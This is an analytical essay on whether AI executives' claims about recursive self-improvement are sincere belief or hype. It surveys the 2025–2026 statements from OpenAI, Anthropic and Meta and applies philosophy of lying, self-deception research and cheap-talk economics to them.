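# Whether sincere belief and hype about AI self-improvement can be told apart

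## What do AI companies say about AI that improves itself?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. In its full form it would need no human researchers, and no company claims to have reached that point. Since mid-2025, however, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems are beginning to help build the next ones. Some of these leaders think AI may do all of this work alone within a few years.

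The idea of AI that improves itself is much older than the AI companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, later opened his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's passage. In October 2025 OpenAI made self-improving AI a company goal and set a deadline for it.

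### Three claims under one name

Discussions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) often conflate three claims that need quite different evidence. The most modest is that AI writes much of a company's code, which can be checked by counting. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark say that more than 80 per cent of the company's newly added code came from Claude, its own model.

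A bigger claim is that AI capabilities improve faster because researchers use AI, which is called AI research acceleration. This doesn't follow from the code figures, because a research project also involves choosing a question, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If writing code takes up 40 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would go less than 1.7 times faster. Favaro and Clark cite the law themselves and report that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code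 and experiments.

In full RSI, AI builds its successor alone. A company that automated nine tenths of its research would still fall short of this if people had to do the rest. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. For *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, Schlak (2026) asked Zitong Yang about full RSI. Yang had just finished a Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI and was days away from starting work at OpenAI. He said current models cannot break down an instruction like "develop a superintelligence" into smaller goals by themselves, and are not good enough at checking their own work. An AI that cannot tell whether its new version is better may stop improving after one round.

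### The statements, in order

- 30 July 2025: Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He described the improvement as "slow for now, but undeniable".
- 28 October 2025: Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief executive and chief scientist of OpenAI, used a livestream to set two targets. They wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Decoder reported the 2028 target as a fully autonomous system, able to run research projects of its own. Altman also said that OpenAI might fail completely.
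- 26 January 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a warning about AI that ran to 20,000 words by the count of Fortune (2026). Claude was already writing much of Anthropic's code, he wrote, and this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next.
- February 2026: OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model which it credited with helping to engineer itself, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026). The detail of the announcement was milder. Codex was speeding up research projects that had occupied people across OpenAI for months or years.
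- 4 May 2026: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a number. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his own newsletter, put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. He did not expect it in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds a shorter-range figure from him, 30 per cent by 2027.
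- 3 June 2026: OpenAI released a policy plan with OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The plan contained the sentence "We also see early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz picked out two days later (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).
- 4 June 2026: The Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company, published Favaro and Clark's essay. On full RSI they wrote "We are not there yet" and called it "not inevitable", but said it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". They sketched three futures. They thought a stall in progress unlikely, saw the evidence pointing to a world where AI does most of the work and people still set its direction, and called full RSI plausible.
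- 8 June 2026: Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, predicted that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". By March 2028, they wrote, OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working in tandem with its own researchers.
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the intern target. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same day Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote of a "strong expectation" that the present speed of progress "could be sustained into recursive self-improvement".
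- 9 September 2026: Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public policy work, was blunter about the present. Fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today", wrote Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, and nobody should pursue it until they can do so safely.
- 10 November 2026: Anthropic released a video for investors ahead of its stock market flotation. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read weblog, transcribed the part with the co-founder Tom Brown. It deals with "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train an equally good model with less computing power. "As we approach recursive self-improvement", the video promises, Claude will find these "entirely by itself".

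These statements differ in strength more than the headlines about them did, and OpenAI's vary even when they concern the same deadline. In October 2025, OpenAI's target for March 2028 was a "true" automated researcher, which according to The Decoder meant full autonomy. By June 2026, OpenAI was saying that it "may" have AI doing a fraction of the research alongside people by that date. In September, the target was again an automated researcher, but "under human supervision". The June wording describes AI research acceleration, while the October wording comes much closer to full RSI, so the same results in March 2028 could fit the June wording but fall short of the October wording.

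The meaning of the term has also shifted. In its blueprint, OpenAI described its "early signs" of RSI as AI development "accelerated by AI". Three months later, Lehane described much the same thing, agents doing research tasks that take people several days, but said, "This is not recursive self-improvement". Lehane's usage is more careful. Journalists have used the term even more broadly. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applies it to models that keep learning after their training has finished, which they can do without designing another model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that his company was exploring this kind of continued learning.

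Clark's forecast is the most specific, though it too leaves room for interpretation. He gives a 60 per cent chance that a system will exist that "could plausibly" build its own successor, which is a weaker claim than that a system will have done so. He thought a demonstration with a smaller model might come within a year or two, and that the most advanced models would be harder because they cost so much and require the work of so many people. He concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but doubts that it needs to. Most progress in the field, he argues, comes from taking a system that works, making it bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI has become very good at this work. If so, AI could improve itself without much creativity, though more slowly.

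Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, co-founded a startup, Recursive Superintelligence, to build AI that improves itself. He told Schlak in July 2026 that he saw a chance of about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Clark's figure is about six times Clune's two-year figure, for a date only five months later. The two men may have had slightly different events in mind, but the difference is hardly large enough to explain that gap. Amodei's "may be only 1–2 years away" gives no probability and is compatible with either man's numbers.

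They also cite different kinds of evidence. Clark says he reasons mainly from public information, such as published papers and test scores, so anyone can examine the same evidence and disagree with him. Pachocki bases his expectation on "internal results" that he does not present in the essay. Favaro and Clark's essay falls between the two because it releases some previously unpublished company data.

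Not everyone inside these companies talks this way. In December 2025, five months after Zuckerberg's letter, two researchers at Meta warned that self-improvement "is fraught with danger, and may take time to fully achieve". Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), proposed building AI that does research with people as the better goal. Clark describes Google DeepMind as the most circumspect of the three leading labs.

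### Who stands to gain

Most of these statements came when the speaker's company stood to gain from people believing them. Meta reported its quarterly earnings on the day of Zuckerberg's letter, and its finance chief told investors to expect another year of steeply rising capital spending. Zuckerberg was also hiring for what he called an "elite, talent-dense team" (Fortune, 2025). A company in that position benefits from patient shareholders and keen recruits. OpenAI's livestream coincided with its conversion into a public benefit corporation, which opened new ways to raise capital, as Shah (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*.

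Anthropic's case has drawn the most comment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public only a week before the June essay and had just overtaken OpenAI with a valuation of $965 billion. As co-founders, Amodei and Clark have a personal stake in that valuation. In the November video, Anthropic explicitly links RSI to money by presenting its compute multipliers to prospective shareholders as an advantage that competitors will find hard to copy.

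Some of the possible gains are political. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks the federal government's AI testing body, CAISI, to "treat RSI as an urgent priority", and asks for federal rules that would override state laws on the same risks, according to material in Mowshowitz's post. A single set of rules would suit a company that now faces several, although the rules Lehane proposes would bind OpenAI too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it wants safety rules in order to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation. In June 2026 it quietly made two new Claude models less helpful to people building advanced AI, on the ground that models could now accelerate their own development. Whatever the motive, much of the burden would have fallen on competitors. Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers, Willison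 records.

Startups in this field raise money on the forecast that AI will improve itself. Recursive Superintelligence, which has no older business to fall back on, raised $650 million in early funding at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*. GV, Google's venture capital arm, co-led the round, so it also profits if others come to believe the forecast.

People who follow the industry disagree sharply about why the speakers say these things. Sceptics see a sales pitch; *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, remarks that science-fiction scenarios may work well "to scare people or persuade them to give you money". Insiders, meaning people who work or recently worked at the companies building the most capable models, answer that they have seen results the public has not. Others suspect that money, hiring and the culture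 of a close-knit group can produce beliefs that are sincere but too strong. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick found in Anthropic's essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", which is compatible with all of these explanations. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) asked "Should we believe them?" about the people who fear a violent acceleration. The question could be about their sincerity or their accuracy, and a forecaster's sincerity doesn't determine whether the forecast is right.

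## What is the difference between a lie, hype and a sincere mistake?

Suppose the head of an AI company says, "AI will soon build itself." Most real statements are more hedged, but this simple version is easier to analyze. There are at least five reasons someone might say it, and only one is that they are lying.

An executive who privately sees a one-in-ten chance that AI will build itself this decade, but says it will happen "soon" because investors are listening, is knowingly exaggerating, and that is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. The definition depends on what the speaker believes, so an executive who lied in 2026 will still have lied if AI does build itself in 2028. Much exaggeration isn't lying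 by this definition. Someone who says AI "could" build itself soon may believe it, and be happy for the audience to hear "will".

An executive may also not care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) is the classic philosophical account of this kind of talk. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without checking whether it is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the crowd to think him a patriot and isn't trying to change what anyone believes about American history. An executive who talks about self-improving AI mainly to look like a visionary is doing much the same. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this indifference to truth "alethic indifference".

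Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy but is still fake because of how it was made. He also thought people could not avoid bullshitting when they had to talk about things they didn't know. Anyone a journalist asks to predict when an unprecedented event will happen is in roughly that position.

In the other three cases the executive believes the claim. Motive may have biased the belief. Someone with a large shareholding may study the promising experiment, dismiss the disappointing one, and not notice the difference. Or selection may have produced the belief. Suppose one researcher in ten in a field expects AI to build itself soon, and these believers are nine times as likely as their colleagues to join a company working on it. Half the company's staff will be believers, though none of them has changed their mind. Finally, the evidence may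 warrant the belief, which can still turn out false. Even if a forecaster is right to put an event at 60 per cent, as Clark did, about four in ten such forecasts should fail.

One announcement can mix sincere belief with hype because several people contribute to it. A researcher may believe a result, a manager may exaggerate it, and a press officer with no opinion on whether it is true may write the headline.

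### Where hype fits

Whether something is hype depends on the claim itself, and people can produce it in almost any state of mind. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines AI hype as claims and descriptions that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022), the philosopher Kristen Intemann treats hype as exaggerating the positive aspects of science in a way that defeats the purpose of communicating it, for instance by leaving people less able to make a sound decision.

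Intemann's main example is a small trial of stem cells in eighteen stroke patients, which the Washington Post reported in June 2016. The researchers had designed the trial to test safety, and it could not show that the treatment worked. The headline described them as "stunned" by an experiment that had helped a patient walk. The lead author warned against overselling the result, but also told the Post about a 71-year-old wheelchair user who was walking again. Six of the eighteen patients had suffered serious adverse effects. Intemann thinks it debatable whether anyone deliberately said anything false, but an ordinary reader would have concluded that the treatment worked, which nobody had shown. She contrasts this with what she calls fraud at Theranos, a blood-testing company that made up claims about what its technology could do.

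The two definitions treat evidence that outsiders can't see differently. Pachocki's appeal to internal results may or may not be hype under the 2024 definition, which doesn't specify whether the support for a claim has to be public. For Intemann, it would depend on the audience. Colleagues who know the limits of an experiment may interpret a bold summary of it correctly, while investors who hear the same summary make bad predictions. She accepts that this makes "hype" partly a value judgement, since people first have to agree on what the communication was for.

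A single word can exaggerate a claim. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine terms that have a narrow technical sense and a much richer everyday one. A well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model was really reasoning, but its title says the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues coin the word "glosslighting" for using a term in a way that evokes the rich sense while keeping the narrow one to fall back on. Their definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A speaker may sincerely mean the narrow sense, and the ambiguity can still bring in money and attention.

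OpenAI's blueprint uses "recursive self-improvement" in a looser sense, but a reader could easily picture a machine designing its successor.

### Belief, responsiveness and truth

The five explanations give different answers to three questions.

| Explanation | Does the speaker believe it? | Would contrary evidence change the belief? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing exaggeration | No, or less strongly than stated | Quite possibly, though the public statement may stay the same | Unknown |
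| Indifference to truth | No settled belief | There is no belief to change | Unknown |
| Belief bent by motive | Yes | Slowly, if at all | Unknown |
| Belief produced by selection | Yes | In individuals perhaps; the group's average may not move | Unknown |
| Belief the evidence warrants | Yes | Yes | Likely, to the degree the evidence supports |

A liar may well have the most accurate private opinion at a company, since he has to keep track of the truth in order to misstate it. Even if every employee is open to argument, selection can keep the company's prevailing view from changing when those who lose faith resign and the company replaces them with believers.

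Now suppose someone leaks the executive's diary and it shows that she meant every word. That rules out knowing exaggeration and indifference to the truth, but her belief could still come from motive, selection or good evidence, which give very different reasons to trust her forecast. Much of the public argument about RSI makes no progress on this point. Insiders respond to the charge that their colleagues are wrong by insisting that they are sincere, while sceptics point to a share sale as if having a motive made the forecast false.

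Responsiveness is the hardest of the three to observe, because decisive evidence about a prediction for 2028 may take a long time to appear. One remedy is to ask the believer in advance what would change her mind. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, objected to Anthropic's essay on the grounds that shortages of data and computing power stand in the way of AI self-improvement. A believer who follows the evidence should be able to say which measurement of those shortages would lower her forecast, and by how much.

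It can be hard to tell from a revised claim whether the person making it is sincere. When OpenAI softened its goal for March 2028, it may have been learning from its results or choosing a target it was surer to hit.

### When sincerity helps the sale

Another reason not to treat sincerity as a defence is that people may deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, as the biologist Robert Trivers proposed. A conscious liar is under stress, which may show in his eyes, voice or sweaty palms. Someone who doesn't know he is deceiving anyone lacks these signs. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers suggested that the mind tends to keep true information unconscious and false information conscious, where other people will encounter it first. He expected self-deception to be common in self-promotion, and cited a survey in which 94 per cent of professors placed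 themselves in the top half of their profession. He also expected it in people's theories about society, which involve so many facts that a self-serving selection is easy to make and hard to spot. People may therefore be prone to self-deception when they hold a theory of history that gives their own employer the leading role.

Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added that self-deception spares people the mental effort of lying and may soften the punishment if they get caught. It also lets people show more confidence than they have reason to, which brings social advantages.

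If believing a claim helps someone persuade others of it, a good persuader would be sincere. The argument doesn't depend on Trivers's divided mind. If investors back the founders with the most conviction, most funded founders will be believers, however strong or weak the evidence is. We would therefore expect to find sincere founders if the marketing reading were wrong, but also if investors had been selecting the best marketers.

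Experimental support for the theory came late, partly because Trivers is a theorist who didn't test the idea until he met von Hippel, according to Scientific American. Researchers have since begun to test whether people who must persuade others come to believe their own case. The magazine also described a study in which teenage boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular over time, but overrating their intelligence seemed to bring no such benefit.

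Philosophers also dispute virtually every aspect of self-deception, including its definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006). When I deceive you, I know the truth and you don't, so to deceive myself in the same way I would have to believe a thing and its opposite at once, and fall for a trick while knowing that I'm playing it. A few philosophers conclude that the idea makes no sense. Alfred Mele avoids the problem by not requiring that self-deception be intentional. In his account, a person enters self-deception if a motive biases how she treats the evidence, the bias leads her to a false belief, and the evidence she had favored the opposite belief. He later added that she consciously sees a significant chance of being wrong, and that she mistakes her reasoning for a proper critical inquiry.

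Outsiders can establish little of this for RSI. Nobody yet knows whether the forecasts are false, and only insiders know what their evidence supports. Calling an executive self-deceived, in Mele's sense, therefore assumes that the forecasts are false, which is the question in dispute. Behaviour offers some clues. In an example from the philosophical literature, a student insists that she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and hurries away when her teacher wants to talk to her. A company that kept announcing faster research but refused to measure its speed would invite a similar suspicion of self-deception.

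Other critics doubt the evolutionary explanation. Van Leeuwen, in *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, finds Trivers's definition inadequate and suspects that self-deception is a by-product of how the mind works. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, object that the theory ignores the moral cost of deceiving people and the question of why anyone would find self-deceivers credible. The objection about credibility seems worth pressing, because an audience that expects self-deception has little reason to be impressed by conviction.

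People sometimes talk themselves into bad news, though not usually, so the fact that Amodei's essay was a warning doesn't rule out self-deception. The standard example is the jealous husband who becomes sure of an affair on scant evidence. One explanation, which Mele favours, is that the husband dreads being made a fool of, so missing a real affair seems worse to him than suspecting an imaginary one, and he needs less evidence to believe in it. Someone who thinks that overlooking an intelligence explosion would be a catastrophe could come to believe in one the same way. By the same reasoning, people should be more careful when a false belief would damage their credibility.

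### How far should a statement move a listener?

The likelihood ratio gives a way to put numbers on all this. Take the probability of an observation if one explanation is right, and divide it by the probability of the same observation if a rival explanation is right. Then multiply the odds you started with by the result:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose you think an executive is as likely as not to believe that AI will soon build itself, which is odds of 1 to 1. A believer would publicly predict it with probability 0.9, and a non-believer in the same job, with the same investors, would do so with probability 0.8. Hearing the prediction therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises your estimate that the executive believes it from 50 per cent to only about 53.

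Suppose a believer would perform an act with probability 0.3 and a non-believer with probability 0.05. Seeing an executive perform it would raise your estimate that they believe from 50 per cent to about 86. Most believers wouldn't perform the act either, but it is still evidence of belief because non-believers are six times less likely to perform it. If the executive doesn't perform it, your estimate drops only to about 42 per cent.

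On the same numbers, silence is stronger evidence than speech. A believer keeps quiet with probability 0.1 and a non-believer with probability 0.2, so if an executive passes up the chance to say that AI will soon build itself, the estimated probability that they believe it falls from 50 per cent to 33.

Ten independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the estimate from 50 per cent to about 76 per cent. An executive who gives ten interviews from one set of talking points would raise it less, because those statements are far from independent.

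All of these figures concern what the speaker believes. Judging whether her claim is true requires a separate likelihood ratio. Suppose that an executive would come to believe in imminent RSI with probability 0.8 if it really were imminent, and with probability 0.6 if it weren't, because motive and selection would largely produce the belief anyway. Then knowing for certain that she is sincere would raise the probability of imminent RSI only from 50 to 57 per cent. How much her sincerity should count depends mostly on the 0.6, which can't be learned from the diary.

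Public statements have such low ratios because speakers give up little to make them. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* uses the term for claims that listeners can't verify and that speakers can falsify without direct loss. The founding model is in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

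If the sender and receiver of a message want exactly the same thing, the sender can tell the truth and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the messages, a result that an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls "babbling". Crawford and Sobel showed that when interests partly align, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in.

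Suppose a company's progress towards RSI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An investor wants her investment to match that number as closely as possible, and the company wants her to invest 0.1 more than that. She can't rely on an exact figure, because she would expect the company to inflate it. But two vague messages can be credible: "modest" for progress below 0.3 and "strong" for anything above. She invests the middle of the range she hears, which is 0.15 for "modest" and 0.65 for "strong". A company at exactly 0.3 wants her to invest 0.4, halfway between those amounts, so it has no preference between the messages. Companies with less progress do better with "modest" and those with more do better with "strong", so none gains by misreporting. However, companies at 0.35 and 0.95 both say "strong", and the investor can't tell them apart. If the company wanted an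 extra 0.25 or more, even these two messages would not be credible. And if it wanted as much money as possible, it would always send whichever message raised the most, and the investor would learn nothing.

So vagueness isn't proof of dishonesty. An honest company might be reduced to phrases like "early signs" and "within a few years" when its listeners know that it has something to sell. But the model assumes that listeners know about this bias. An investor who doesn't, and who takes "strong" to mean 0.9, will invest too much.

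A speaker's reason to exaggerate also depends on the audience. Crawford and Sobel found that messages can carry more information when the speaker's and listener's preferences are closer. A research head who tells her own team what next year's models will do needs the team to plan well, so she has less reason to inflate the forecast than she would in front of shareholders.

Claims about AI self-improvement are better evidence of sincerity when the speaker has more to lose by making them. Saying "soon" on a podcast carries little risk, while the same word in a share prospectus can lead to a lawsuit. Turning down a large sum of money because of what one expects AI to do is stronger evidence still, since few people would do that for a belief they didn't hold.

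## Why do sceptics call the talk marketing?

Most of the people who predict self-improving AI work for companies that profit from the prediction. These companies need huge sums for chips and data centres, and few things would be worth more to an investor than a share in a machine that designs its own successor. A company risks little by predicting such a machine, because it will have its money before anyone can check the forecast. Sceptics therefore argue that companies would say much the same things whether or not AI was close to improving itself.

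### What the talk earns

A higher valuation is the most obvious gain. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its flotation, 45 per cent more than at the time of the June essay. Many other things could explain the rise, but self-improvement gives investors an unusual reason to pay. A normal technical lead shrinks as competitors copy it, while a company whose AI improved itself might pull further ahead every month. Anyone who believes that should pay a lot for a company that is only slightly ahead. The forecast also helps justify spending, since faster development requires more computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*.

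The story may also appeal to recruits. A researcher choosing between offers might want to be where the decisive work happens, especially if she thinks AI will do most of the work afterwards. Zuckerberg was hiring when he wrote of his "glimpses", though it's hard to know whether the letter persuaded anyone to join.

The effect on the press is easier to see. Nolan reported that Anthropic's essay had gone viral by the next day. An analyst in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* found it "potentially scary because it's also great marketing". The computer scientist Cal Newport called it "a classic of the form" in a New York Times article quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026).

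Regulation could also help the companies that ask for it. Mandatory safety tests cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they can keep newcomers out. Two days after the essay, Invezz's *Recursive self-improvement* (2026) carried an AI-generated recommendation to invest in Anthropic, on the grounds that urging a slowdown while growing fast "creates a durable moat" (a lasting barrier against competitors). This shows that a safety warning can be turned into investment advice, though it isn't evidence of Anthropic's intentions. The main risk listed in the recommendation was a backlash from people who saw the safety campaign as self-serving.

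A company that warns of losing control of its product is also telling customers that the product is extremely powerful. On a technical forum, one programmer reacted to Anthropic's essay by calling this kind of warning "sales-by-fear". Some sceptics suspect the same motive when a company withholds a model as too dangerous to release.

### Three days in June

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share offering on 1 June 2026 and published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. Nolan's report placed the filing in the previous week, but Rentier Digital's *Anthropic Said AI Might Build Itself. Then Filed for IPO* points out that the gap was only three days and argues that "the timing is the point".

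How much of a coincidence this would have been depends partly on how often people at Anthropic made prominent statements about AI taking over AI research. They did so in three of the eighteen weeks before the filing. The first statement was Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January, at the start of that period. A week later, in *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) endorsed the conclusions of a workshop on automated AI research, including that such research could cause "major strategic surprise" and that experts disagreed a lot about its speed. In early May, Clark published his 60 per cent forecast and repeated the gist of it in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

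On that record, a company that timed its statements without regard to the filing would have had about a one-in-six chance of making such a statement that week. If a company that wanted to promote its shares would have chosen that week half the time, the likelihood ratio is 3, so someone who was 50 per cent sure that Anthropic picked the week on purpose should become 75 per cent sure. A fuller count of Anthropic's statements would lower that final percentage.

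Even if Anthropic did pick the week, we learn little from that about what Favaro and Clark believe. People with a sincere warning also want to be read, and a company attracts more readers when it is about to go public. The earlier statements show that Anthropic didn't invent its forecast for the filing. But the motive could still have come before the belief, because a company can want investors long before it files anything.

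It's easy to see suspicious timing in hindsight. *RSI Is the New AGI* lists OpenAI among the companies that took advantage of the attention to Anthropic's essay, citing OpenAI's sentence about "early signs" of RSI. But OpenAI released that sentence on 3 June, the day before the essay appeared. It had also written about the dangers of RSI in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

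The timing argument also assumes that frightening people helps to sell shares. Newport had suggested the opposite a month earlier. According to a summary of an episode of his podcast, Deep Questions with Cal Newport (2026), he thought upcoming public offerings were among the pressures making AI executives retreat from apocalyptic talk. He traced that talk to the culture the founders came from and didn't think it was necessarily calculated marketing. An article in the Miami Herald pointed out that a pause in development would limit the revenue that justifies Anthropic's price, and proposed checking whether the warning still appears in the public offering document. Perhaps investors read the essay for what it says about fast progress and skip the part about losing control, in which case the warning did little to sell shares.

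### What the critics argue

The best-known critics say less about money than readers might expect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Anthropic's essay was "to some degree" a bait and switch. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he complained that the company was trying to terrify people about losing control of AI when all it had shown was "just faster coding", with people in charge throughout. But he called the progress real and thought the case for slowing down AI research deserved consideration.

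One reader of Marcus's post wrote that the main goal of Anthropic's marketing people was to pump up the share price before the flotation. Another made a better point, comparing Anthropic's 80 per cent figure to a programmer boasting that a compiler had produced 80 per cent of his byte code. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run.) The comparison could be right even if everyone at Anthropic had pure motives.

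Confusingly, Marcus uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the coding tools themselves, so he counts it as achieved. He is closer to Anthropic than his tone suggests, since Favaro and Clark also say that AI cannot yet build its successor alone. His main disagreement with Clark is over what AI still lacks. Marcus thinks that matching everything a person can do will take new ideas, while Clark thinks AI can get a long way towards building its successor by scaling up and repairing what already works.

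Salvaggio also argues mainly from technical limits, comparing a closed loop of AI improvement to a microphone placed next to its own speaker. Companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which works well for code and mathematics. A computer can't check the choice of a research question in the same way, so he sees no reason to assume that better coding brings better research judgement. He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions taken from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could handle the engineering, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

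Models have changed so quickly that an experiment from the summer is already a weak guide to the newest ones. Salvaggio also expects believers to reply that nobody thought those models capable of full RSI anyway. He mentions the flotation, and notes that Anthropic commissioned and partly redacted an outside evaluation that others cite as evidence of acceleration. But his technical objections don't depend on Anthropic having a commercial motive.

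In *Hyster-AI*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) writes that fears of all-powerful models escaping human control have no basis in reality. He grants that recursive self-improvement sounds concerning on its face, but says "doomers" have worked themselves up over it. People who are panicking presumably believe what they say, so Higgins is closer to accusing them of sincere error than of marketing.

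The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come closest to calling the talk marketing. In a passage of their book *The AI Con* quoted by Religion News Service, they write that some people who sign public statements about AI risk are truly worried, while others are engaged in "a running of the con". They see enthusiasts and doomsayers as alike because both assume that AI is inevitable and will be powerful and autonomous. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) describes a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god", but calls its story "ultimately the narrative of Big Tech".

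So Bender and Hanna's argument doesn't require Clark to be lying. A company can employ and publish a true believer whose beliefs happen to be good for business. This version of the marketing reading is more plausible than one in which everybody is pretending, but it is harder to test, since proof that Clark meant every word wouldn't count against it. Newport takes a similar view. *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* calls RSI talk a "rhetorical crutch" for avoiding technical detail, but Newport accepts reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe humanity's fate depends on the race they are in.

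Bender and Hanna's argument is weaker when it turns to the technology. Their book calls the evidence for the doomsayers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent, and Bender (2025), in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction*, likens some of those scenarios to bad fan fiction. The blogger benthams, in *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that their account of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020 but hasn't been updated since. Someone who underrates today's systems will probably find any forecast about future ones absurd and look for a motive to explain it.

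### How critics and investors help the claim along

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a seller's claims and exaggerates them. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, found the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Zuckerberg keeps advertising to investors. Meta tells advertisers that it is amazingly good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds objects to the sales pitch but still accepts it as true. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to fears about AI.

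A campaigner who cites Anthropic's essay as proof that people are about to lose control of AI, and leaves out the essay's caveats, is producing criti-hype. But warnings about RSI often come from the companies themselves rather than from critics. The label also fits only if the seller is exaggerating. If Meta really had a mind-control ray, warning people about it would be a public service. We therefore can't call a warning about RSI criti-hype unless we know that the companies' forecasts are inflated.

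Scholars in a field called the sociology of expectations study the effects promises have before anyone knows whether they will come true. Collective excitement about an innovation draws in money and people, creates pressure to act fast and clouds judgement, according to an essay on the website of 4S, a society for the study of science and technology. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described how a promise turns into an obligation. Researchers promise a result to win support, sponsors pay for it, and the researchers then have to deliver. Rivals who doubt the promise may join in anyway to avoid being left behind if it comes true. Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues drew this work together in a 2006 article, treating expectations both as predictions about a technology and as forces that help to shape it.

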